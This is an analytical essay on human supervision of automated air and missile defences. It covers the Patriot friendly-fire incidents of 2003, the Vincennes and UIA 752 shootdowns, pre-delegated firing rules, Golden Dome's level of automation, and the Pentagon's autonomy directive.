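The safeguard required a human action before launch, but the action that prepared the launchers also released the missile. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

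Between these two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule in effect made Patriot unusable. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

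### What the 18 percent means

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine stopped ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, which gives the Army's fratricide rate of 18 percent. *Machine Failing* reports 25 percent, or three of 12, because it adds the F-16 incident. Patriot didn't fire at the F-16, so the Army's figure is the better measure of mistaken shots.

The software could have misidentified far fewer than one object in five, because that figure counts only the objects that were engaged. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft flew within range during the war and the software mislabelled two of them as missiles. It would have been right about 99.8 percent of the friendly aircraft, but with only nine real missiles to shoot at, those two mistakes would still make up 18 percent of the engagements.

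The same arithmetic can make a system look safer than it is. If the enemy had fired 198 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, the fratricide rate would have been 1 percent, even though each friendly aircraft would have been in just as much danger.

Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true fratricide rate were only 5 percent, two or more of eleven engagements would still be fratricides about one time in ten.

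### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the accidents had happened. Hawley's team concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army had trained them to do.

Years before the war, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army and its contractors neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 then gave the Army more confidence in automatic fire. Afterwards, the Army cut training and used less experienced crews.

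Patriot crews trained largely on drills they learned by rote. The Army's board of inquiry described the system as too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". A soldier could pass by completing each procedure correctly, without having to decide that the computer was wrong.

Hawley's best-known lesson from this is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Even if the crew can approve or stop each shot, they will follow the software's recommendations when they have no grounds for disagreeing with it, and the system will hit the same targets as it would with nobody there.

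This is well supported. Hawley warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he says a member of the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also recommended more operator control and harder training. However, much of the public detail comes from Hawley himself, because the full reports of the Army's inquiry and the board are classified.

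The Army changed the equipment as well as the training. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting the launchers on standby, but avoids the ambiguous order. Trainees also now learn how to query the system to find out why it classified a track as it did.

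These changes didn't solve the problem. The Army no longer thought two people in a van could run engagements, so in 2006 it tested new software together with a larger battalion command post. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still far too common. The crews had completed their training without reaching the required performance, which made it hard to tell how much the new command post helped. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred whenever a test departed from its script.

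By then he also no longer knew what "adequately trained" would mean for people supervising such a system, and he thought it might be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. If he is right, better training would reduce the errors but could not by itself make the supervisor a dependable safeguard.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner appeared on its radar. The crew identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

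The official inquiry found that Aegis had supplied the correct altitude and that the airliner was climbing, so the word "descending" did not come from a radar error. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis had identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but *Machine Failing* makes only the claim about altitude.

Several explanations have some evidence behind them. One is that the display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator who saw 9,000 feet and later 10,000 had to remember the first number and compare the two during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, recalls pressing in the mid-1970s for an indicator of the change. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. The crew may also have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the airliner approached.

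Another possibility is that someone on the Vincennes checked the airliner's altitude using an outdated track number. A second American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft under a different number. According to a later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, the computer merged the two tracks, kept the Sides's number, and gave the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy plane, which was descending.

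The inquiry stressed that the crew expected an attack, and investigators thought they had interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Later studies put more weight on the displays and the large amount of information. These accounts are compatible, because a crew expecting an attack will more easily believe a false report that an aircraft is descending.

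The Vincennes complicates the lesson of the Patriot cases, in which operators acted on false information from the software. The cruiser's crew had the aircraft's correct altitude but acted on a false one. They also had far longer than 10 seconds to decide, so extra time does not guarantee a better decision.

If Dotterway's reconstruction is correct, the case also bears on coordinated defence. Launchers that share tracks need software to decide when two ships or batteries are following the same object. Whenever the software merges two tracks, someone may still be using the old track number.

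### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, its air defences were on alert but civilian flights continued. Minutes after Flight 752 took off from Tehran, a Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard. Bode and Watts include the shootdown among the air defence failures they examine.

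Iran's civil aviation authority said in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so the directions on their display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre. He then fired without the approval his orders required. A Guards commander had earlier said the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide.

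This is a state's account of its own forces, and Canada, many of whose citizens and residents died, judged it incomplete and poorly supported. If the account is broadly right, the rules required the operator to get approval before firing, but the launcher could fire without it, so the operator was still able to fire when the link failed. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner without anyone having to recognise it in 10 seconds.

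### How far do organisation and training explain the difference?

Patriot and Aegis have much the same operating modes, but Kahn and colleagues show that the Army and the Navy used them differently. For the Patriot crew, the table also draws on Hawley.

| | Army with Patriot, around 2003 | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement by default | People make the decisions where possible |
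| Who judges the track | Two people in the control station, with a battalion post above them | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| What crews learned about the system | React quickly and trust it | Its equipment may be faulty, and the crew is responsible |

The comparison shows that the technology doesn't determine how people use it. An organisation can add staff, choose a different default and teach crews to expect faults. The Army evidently saw merit in the Navy's approach, because the new Patriot command post resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

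The evidence that the Navy's approach is safer is much weaker. The Vincennes killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shots, despite its larger crew, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. In December 2024, a month after they published, another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on its carrier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the crew had misidentified the jet as a threat. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

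The two services also had different missions. Patriot's targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which leave little time to react, and it operated in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly and civilian aircraft that each system tracked under similar conditions, and how many of them it fired at. Without those figures, two accidents on each side are too few to separate the effect of organisation from that of the mission.

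Practice can also differ from doctrine. The US Navy wanted people to make the decisions, but *Machine Failing* cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer said one of the Vincennes's tactical officers stuck notes on his screen instead of using it to follow threats. Telling an officer to question the computer does little good if he isn't comfortable reading its output.

### When the defence does not fire

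Supervised defences can also fail by doing nothing. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers.

*Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. To follow a fast missile, the computer predicts its next position and searches there. A ballistic missile flying at 1,500 metres per second covers 150 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error can put the search in the wrong place. Technical specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

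A supervisor watching for wrong targets would not have caught this, because the screen showed none. The crew could have restarted the computer beforehand, but only if someone had told them why it mattered.

On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The defenders fired no interceptor at it. Early press accounts, citing unnamed American officials, gave different reasons. Some suggested that the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one due back at about the same time, and others suggested that it had flown too low for them to detect.

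The difference matters for human control. If the defenders mistook the drone for one of their own, they made the opposite of the Tornado error, and an automatic mode using the same identification would also have held fire. If nobody detected the drone, there was no decision for a person or a computer to make.

Tower 22 also shows why a defence can't simply become more cautious after a fratricide. A stricter identification rule that is sensible on a quiet day could be disastrous in a saturation attack. Suppose the rule saves one friendly aircraft in every 1,000 that fly past but makes the defence ignore one hostile drone in ten. It would let one extra drone through in an attack by ten, and 30 in an attack by 300.

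### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake.

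That wording suggests a missile battery on the ground. The next day, unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible. A former American fighter pilot thought the survival of all six crew members pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that one F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

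Central Command had opened an investigation, but seven months later there was no sign of a public result. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the jets as lost to friendly fire and cited only Central Command's report of 2 March.

Nothing published so far indicates that artificial intelligence or automatic fire played a part. If the fighter account is correct, a pilot probably made the mistake, and the case reveals little about supervising automated defences. It does show how easily forces can misidentify each other in crowded airspace. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es were transmitting their friend-or-foe codes. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

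### Sorting the causes

Each of the well-documented accidents had more than one cause. The table gives one clear example of each kind of failure and something that might have prevented it.

| Kind of failure | Clear example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Patriot labelled a Tornado as a missile | A reliable friend-or-foe reply, or a check against another sensor |
| Interface | Aegis showed altitude without its direction of change | An indicator for climb or descent |
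| Training | An order to get ready caused a launch | Practice with launchers on standby in automatic mode |
| Command climate | Patriot crews learned to trust the system without question | Telling crews about errors found in tests |
| Software | Patriot's timing error at Dhahran | Installing the correction, or restarting the computer |

Nearly all the mistaken shootdowns involved a failure to identify the target correctly. According to *Machine Failing*, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in 2003 and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

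*Machine Failing* points to the way the American military developed software. Projects usually went through a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing, and the people who would use the software had little say until the end, when changes were expensive. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley joked that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could have changed its settings. The Army fielded that interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

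On this view, people who blame a crew's training overlook earlier errors in the system's design. The 153-page report of the Vincennes inquiry mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. The omission justifies criticism of the investigators, but it doesn't show that design mattered more than training. Some of the evidence comes from engineers recalling, long after a disaster, arguments they had lost. Even if operators had been involved earlier, they might not have found the ghost tracks, which appeared only when several radars worked close together.

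Either better training or a better display might have saved the F/A-18. A director who knew that ready launchers would fire at once would probably have given a different order, even with the flawed design. If the display had warned "this will launch", a less experienced director might also have avoided the loss. During a saturation attack, such a warning is more dependable than training because it doesn't rely on someone remembering a detail under pressure.

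### What the person in the chain contributed

Putting a person between the software and the launch did not prevent these accidents, because a person can pass on the system's error or add a new one. An operator probably approved the shot at the Tornado, and a director unintentionally released the missile that hit the F/A-18. On the Vincennes, the crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

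A person can act as a check on the software only if they have information it lacks and enough time to use it. An operator who sees only the same false track as the software has no reason to refuse to fire. A second radar or a call to air traffic control could provide one, but a large attack often leaves no time for either. Hawley accepts this, and supports a high degree of automation against many ballistic missiles at once. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed.

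These accidents do not show how often operators prevent mistaken shots, because inquiries follow disasters and therefore examine the occasions on which the crew failed. Suppose the software recommends 20 mistaken shots over several years and operators stop 18 of them. The public learns of two shootdowns, both with an operator supervising. The public record would look the same if the software had recommended only two mistaken shots and the operators had stopped neither.

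Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, but there is no published record of how many there were or who prevented the aircraft from being shot down. Successful engagements are almost as poorly documented. In his 2007 study, Hawley investigates how two Patriot engagements in 2003 went wrong, but gives only one sentence to the nine that stopped missiles. He doesn't say whether an operator questioned any of those nine tracks or whether the automatic mode handled them alone.

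## Who holds authority when no one can approve each shot?

When there is no time to consider each shot, a commander can authorise the system in advance to fire under stated conditions, so that nobody has to approve each launch. This is called pre-delegation. The launch still follows from the commander's decision, even if the commander is asleep when it happens.

Granting no authority in advance also has consequences. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, an opinion article by two supporters of American missile defence, write that the base detected the drones but couldn't establish their intent. Nobody held the authority to act, they write, and faster computers would not have changed that.

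### What a commander can fix in advance

The simplest settings are weapons-control orders. American and NATO air defence units use three:

- Under weapons hold, units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under weapons tight, they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

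The orders determine what happens when a crew is unsure. Suppose an aircraft doesn't answer the coded friend-or-foe query but has done nothing threatening. The battery leaves it alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. A commander can give different orders for different areas and for different kinds of target, such as helicopters and drones.

How much weapons tight restricts a unit depends on the definition of "hostile". If the rules define every unidentified object in a closed zone as hostile, a unit under weapons tight can fire at much the same things as a unit under weapons free.

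Aegis crews can be more precise. They enter doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the ship's computer checks against its tracks. The "if" part can specify an object's identity, position, speed, height and heading. The "then" part can label the track, alert the crew or start an engagement. A hypothetical statement could make the ship engage anything that comes within 30 km, flies below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second, and doesn't identify itself as friendly. A cruise missile would meet those conditions, but so would a friendly fighter flying low and fast with a broken transponder. Crews can switch statements on and off, so a captain can use one set in the open ocean and a more cautious one near an airport.

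A commander can also limit how many interceptors each target gets and how long the permission lasts, and decide which targets come first. Priority matters most for weapons that are slow to switch targets. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of lasers, which must stay on one drone for several seconds. They note that the specification for Firefly, an American anti-drone laser, covers what the laser can detect and defeat but not what it should engage first.

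Finally, the commander decides which targets always need a person's approval. Crewed aircraft are the obvious choice, and Patriot crews already engage them only in manual mode. But radar can't show whether anyone is aboard, so the commander has to define "crewed" by conditions the system can measure, and some crewed aircraft will not meet them.

### A rule set for 50 drones

Suppose 50 drones approach a base from the east. Forty-two have propellers and fly at 50 metres per second, and eight have jet engines and fly at 125. Four friendly fighters, short of fuel, are returning through a corridor to the south. The base has 90 interceptors and one person to approve shots. The figures are invented, but the time limits match those in the earlier table of threats.

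The commander has allowed automatic fire only at tracks that meet every condition below.

| Setting | Condition for automatic fire |
|---|---|
| Zone | East of the base, 3 to 15 km away, below 500 metres |
| Speed | 30 to 60 metres per second |
| Heading | Within 20 degrees of the base for at least 10 seconds |
| Identity | No friendly reply, and two radars agree on the track |
| Interceptors | One per drone, a second only after a miss, and none once the stock falls to 20 |
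| Duration | 20 minutes, after which every shot needs approval |
| Always needs a person | Any track that fails a condition, and everything in the southern corridor |

The 42 propeller drones meet the conditions, so the system engages them without operator approval. They take four minutes to cross the zone. The eight jet-powered drones are too fast for the automatic rule, so the operator has to decide on each. Eight decisions at 10 seconds each take 80 seconds, and the operator has 110. If two of the fighters stray from the corridor, checking them brings the total to 100 seconds. If all four stray, the total is 120 seconds, and a jet-powered drone may get through.

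Without the rules, the operator would need 500 seconds to approve all 50 shots. Even against the slow drones, the operator would have only 350 seconds, so about 15 drones would get through.

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting and guides itself, defending against the 42 propeller drones takes about 50 interceptors on average. The jet-powered drones take between 8 and 16 more, so the last 20 should stay in reserve for a second wave. On average, one or two propeller drones would still get through, even if the rules worked as the commander intended.

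Much can depend on the speed limit the commander sets. A fighter coming in to land slows to roughly 75 metres per second, flies low and points straight at the runway. If the upper limit were 80 metres per second instead of 60, only the corridor and the friend-or-foe reply would distinguish the fighter from a drone.

A helicopter is harder to protect. Suppose a rescue helicopter carrying a wounded soldier has a dead transponder and takes a short cut from the east at 55 metres per second. It meets every condition for firing, so the system fires. The commander never intended to permit this, but nothing in the rules prevents it.

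Lowering the speed limit to 45 would spare the helicopter, but would also return the decisions on all 42 propeller drones to the operator. The commander could instead ban friendly flights from the eastern zone for those 20 minutes. The ban protects the helicopter only if its pilot gets the message, and the wounded soldier may have to wait. Pre-delegation therefore depends on controlling the airspace as well as the weapon.

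An enemy who discovers the rules can exploit them, for example by sending all 50 drones through the southern corridor. Every one would then need approval, and the operator would run out of time again. The commander can move the corridor, but friendly pilots then have to learn the new route before the enemy does.

### Golden Dome and its changing level of automation

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in Golden Dome, a planned defence of the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and drones. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. But the Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over two decades, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission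 by 2028*.

The first stage, due in 2028, is much narrower. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, it is meant to stop either a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, which aims to kill the country's leaders. The full version would follow by 2035 and include interceptors in orbit.

Golden Dome's command and control (C2) would connect existing systems with new ones. Guetlein called it a "glue layer" at an April hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing Golden Dome for operations, describes the aim as "any sensor, best shooter". A command post in one state could direct an interceptor in another, using tracking data from a radar in a third.

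Gopalaswamy and Dant report that Guetlein said on 14 September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. It can move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates, he said.

Others want to go further. In Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025), Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, says that command and control against massed missile attacks must make decisions without human input. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells the Leonidas microwave weapon, expects a more gradual change in drone defence. He says in Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) that people will begin in the loop and eventually end up outside it, once they trust the system.

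Time pressure differs between the parts of Golden Dome, so a single level of automation for all of it is hard to justify. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but its engines burn for only three to five minutes, and the planned orbiting interceptors have to reach it during that burn. Suppose the engines burn for four minutes, satellites need one minute to confirm the launch, and the interceptor needs two minutes to arrive. That leaves one minute in total for all human decisions about all the missiles. Ground-based interceptors that attack the warheads later could leave more time for approval, at least in a small attack.

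### Who raises the level, and who lowers it?

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that people cannot act on thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein describes a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system may then carry out on its own.

If a commander has to raise the level, the decision takes time. In the earlier case of twenty missiles 100 seconds away, the last useful launch comes 70 seconds after detection, so a commander who takes 60 seconds to authorise automatic fire leaves 10 seconds for all the launches. Raising the level before the missiles appear on radar would avoid this delay, but the commander would have to rely on an intelligence warning or a satellite detection, which gives less information about what is coming. Friendly and civilian aircraft are also more likely to be flying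 normally at that stage.

Software could raise the level of automation much faster, for example whenever ten hostile tracks appear within 30 seconds. An attacker could then send nine missiles at a time to keep human approval in place, or ten cheap decoys to remove it. A fault could also remove it. The false missile tracks that Patriot radars produced in 2003 would have counted towards the ten, so the system might have switched to automatic fire when its tracks were unreliable.

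One compromise is to require both a person's approval and a measurable condition. A commander could authorise a higher level of automation for the next hour, and the system could use it only if ten tracks appeared and two different kinds of sensor confirmed them. This makes a false alarm less likely to start automatic firing, but the defence would stay at the lower level if an attack came outside that hour or one of the sensors failed.

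Lowering the level of automation may be harder because attacks often come in waves. An officer who restores human approval after the first wave will take the blame if the second gets through. Leaving automatic fire on looks safer, although friendly aircraft may be returning by then. The 20-minute limit in the base's rules helps because automatic fire ends unless someone renews it, so the officer has to justify keeping it on rather than turning it off.

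Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write Golden Dome's rules in advance and practise using them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn civilians within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement. Israel has tested those rules against thousands of real launches. But a false warning sends people to a shelter needlessly, while a mistaken interception can kill a pilot, so rules that are good enough for sirens may not be safe enough for firing missiles. Orbiting interceptors will also have no comparable record before their first real use.

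They also argue that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. Guetlein told senators that 11 companies were already working together on Golden Dome's C2. Both accounts may be correct, because companies can build software that carries out firing rules before anyone has settled those rules. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the C2 system has passed several tests, according to the programme's deputy director, but that details are scarce. The results show little about human control unless we know how automated the system was and whether anyone tried to reduce the automation during the tests.

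### How authority moves up and down

The person who writes a rule for automatic fire decides about everything that will meet its conditions, perhaps across a whole country, whereas a Patriot officer in manual mode decides about one aircraft. Authority therefore moves up the chain of command to people who may never see the individual tracks.

For Golden Dome, many of these people will probably work for Northern Command, which defends the American homeland and which Guetlein calls his "number one customer". The command has sent a major general and other staff to his office. Space Command also has a stake. Its commander, General Stephen Whiting, told an audience that he wanted the new capabilities to "nest right into" its overall C2, according to Aerospace America. It remains unclear which command would sign the rules for an interceptor in orbit.

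Some authority also moves down into the software. A commander may write "engage hostile drones", but the software requires numbers, such as the minimum confidence that a track is a drone. Suppose an engineer lowers that threshold from 99 to 95 percent. If the confidence figures are accurate, the least certain shots the system is allowed to take will be wrong 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 100. Lowering the threshold is a decision about acceptable risk, though it could easily be mistaken for a technical adjustment.

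Updates can change what a rule covers without changing its wording. For example, an update that changes how software recognises a drone also changes which objects a rule about drones allows it to shoot. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the same Senate hearing that forces in recent fighting had changed their tactics within a day of seeing the enemy do so. He also mentioned hundreds of updates over two years to Aegis, THAAD and the network that links missile defences. Even 200 would average one every three or four days. Many may have nothing to do with identification, but the commander who signed a rule should know about any update that changes what the rule covers before that update takes effect.

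### Smaller crews, allies and broken links

A crew large enough for a normal attack may be too small when the automation stops working. With automatic fire, one operator can handle the eight doubtful drones in the example, which makes a smaller crew tempting. But if one radar fails, no track can meet the condition that two radars agree, so all 50 shots need approval. One operator would need 500 seconds, and only 350 are available. Two operators could finish in 250 seconds if they divided the list properly.

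Lieutenant General Sean Gainey wants systems that choose interceptors automatically, but he told Defense One in 2025 that adding sensors, intelligence and personnel mattered more than relying only on autonomous weapons. After retiring, he noted in MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says* that current defences still don't fully meet the demands that coordinated drone swarms place on operators.

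Allies complicate the rules further, because one country may allow automatic fire at drones while its neighbour requires a person to approve every shot. Guetlein expects allies to contribute to Golden Dome eventually, and Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the C2 system could also spread to American forces overseas, who often fight alongside other countries.

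The computer that assigns weapons needs information about such differences before an attack. In the earlier assignment example, the best plan sent interceptor 1 to target B and interceptor 2 to target A, with an expected loss of 5.4. Suppose interceptor 2 belongs to an ally whose officer can't approve the shot in time. If interceptor 1 has already gone to B, the expected loss rises to 12.4. If the plan had treated interceptor 2 as unavailable from the start, it would have sent interceptor 1 to A, and the expected loss would have risen only to 10.

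Broken links raise a similar problem. Guetlein contrasts overseas batteries, which must be able to fight alone, with a homeland defence that networks its parts together. He also told senators that, where possible, those parts would be able to operate independently if they lost the network. Someone has to decide in advance which rules a disconnected launcher should follow:

- If it keeps the last rules it received, it can continue defending, but it won't know about a new corridor for friendly aircraft.
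- If it goes back to human approval, its crew may have too little time and may see only part of the battle.
- If it stops firing, it can't hit a friendly aircraft, but an enemy can disable it by jamming the link.

A time limit reduces the danger that a base will keep following outdated rules. If the base in the example loses contact 12 minutes into its 20-minute permission, automatic fire can continue for only eight more minutes. The crew then has to approve each shot, so it still needs to know how to fight without the network.

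### Who answers for the helicopter?

If the base's system shoots down the rescue helicopter, several people will have contributed. The commander signed a rule that allowed the shot. An airspace officer failed to keep the helicopter out of the zone. An engineer decided what counted as two radars agreeing. The operator could have stopped the shot but was busy with the jet-powered drones. Each may have acted reasonably and can say that someone else was responsible.

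The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes this problem in military space operations, where software follows rules people wrote months earlier and acts within milliseconds, before anyone accountable can reconstruct the decision. The problem would be worse in a large air defence battle, because people would have to reconstruct dozens of engagements afterwards.

It would be easier to assign responsibility with a record of the rules in force, who approved them, the software version, and each sensor's readings before the shot. The commander could also assign duties beforehand. For example, one officer could be responsible for keeping friendly aircraft out of the zone, and the operator only for the tracks that the system referred to a person. Without these steps, investigators may focus on the operator simply for being the last person who could have intervened. Each person's legal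 obligations are a separate matter.

### Is a rule written in advance real control?

There is a good case that setting the rules in advance is a form of human control. A commander can spend hours on the rules, consult pilots and lawyers, and test different speed limits against a map. An operator approving a shot may have 10 seconds and no information that the software lacks. If human control means that a person's judgement determines what the system destroys, a careful rule may give people more control than 50 hurried approvals.

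The objection is that the commander judges only a category of target, and nobody decides that a particular object should be destroyed. A rescue helicopter could be shot down because it fits a category drawn up by someone who didn't think of rescue helicopters. Adding a condition for them would prevent that mistake, but not others that nobody foresaw.

How much control a commander has depends largely on how far conditions can change between writing the rule and firing. If the rule covers slow, low objects in a closed zone for the next 20 minutes, the commander has a fairly good idea of what the system might meet, so the control seems real, though imperfect. A standing order to engage anything that looks hostile during a major attack gives far less control, because the person who signs it can hardly guess what the system will shoot at. Golden Dome's rules will have to be ready long before an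 attack, so they will probably need more frequent review and tighter limits than the base's rules.

A commander can test a rule by replaying recorded air traffic and counting how many friendly aircraft the system would have fired at. If it would have fired at none of 3,000 recorded flights, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The recordings would also come mostly from quiet days, and they would not include a rescue helicopter taking a short cut with a failed transponder unless someone added one.

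## What do law and policy require of human control?

An American commander who authorises automatic fire in advance does so under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy specifically mentions saturation attacks and makes defences against them easier to approve than most other autonomous weapons.

### The American rule

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense covers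 broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

On that reading, the commander in the example of 50 drones exercised judgement by choosing the zone, the speed range and the 20-minute limit. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

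Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

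The directive exempts most air defence from this review. The exemption covers weapons that work under an operator's supervision and engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must protect an installation with people in it or a platform, such as a ship, with people aboard. The weapon can be located elsewhere and defend the site over a network. Phalanx on a crewed ship qualifies, as does a Patriot battery guarding an airbase against missiles.

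The exemption applies only to the senior review. The developers must still test the weapon, train its operators, give them understandable controls and obtain a legal review. Officials should also document why they consider the weapon exempt.

Some of the exemption's wording is ambiguous. "Materiel" means equipment, which clearly includes missiles and drones. It also includes fighter jets, but the directive doesn't explain how the exemption treats a jet with a pilot inside. Golden Dome's planned orbiting interceptors would protect a whole country, which hardly fits "local defense", so they would probably need the senior review or a waiver.

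The directive also defines supervision loosely. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for a veto and no maximum number of engagements per person. A system with a reliable stop button could probably qualify as supervised even if its supervisor had time to check only three of twenty engagements.

Outsiders can see little of how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and, until 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous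 weapons. An exempt air defence system needs no waiver, so it might appear in the annual report but not in a waiver notice.

### Did the directive change in 2026?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

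CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter a great deal to coordinated defence, because at present a review could look at each launcher and pay less attention to the program that assigns targets to all of them. In July, Just Security published a more modest proposal to keep the directive's structure and tighten its definitions.

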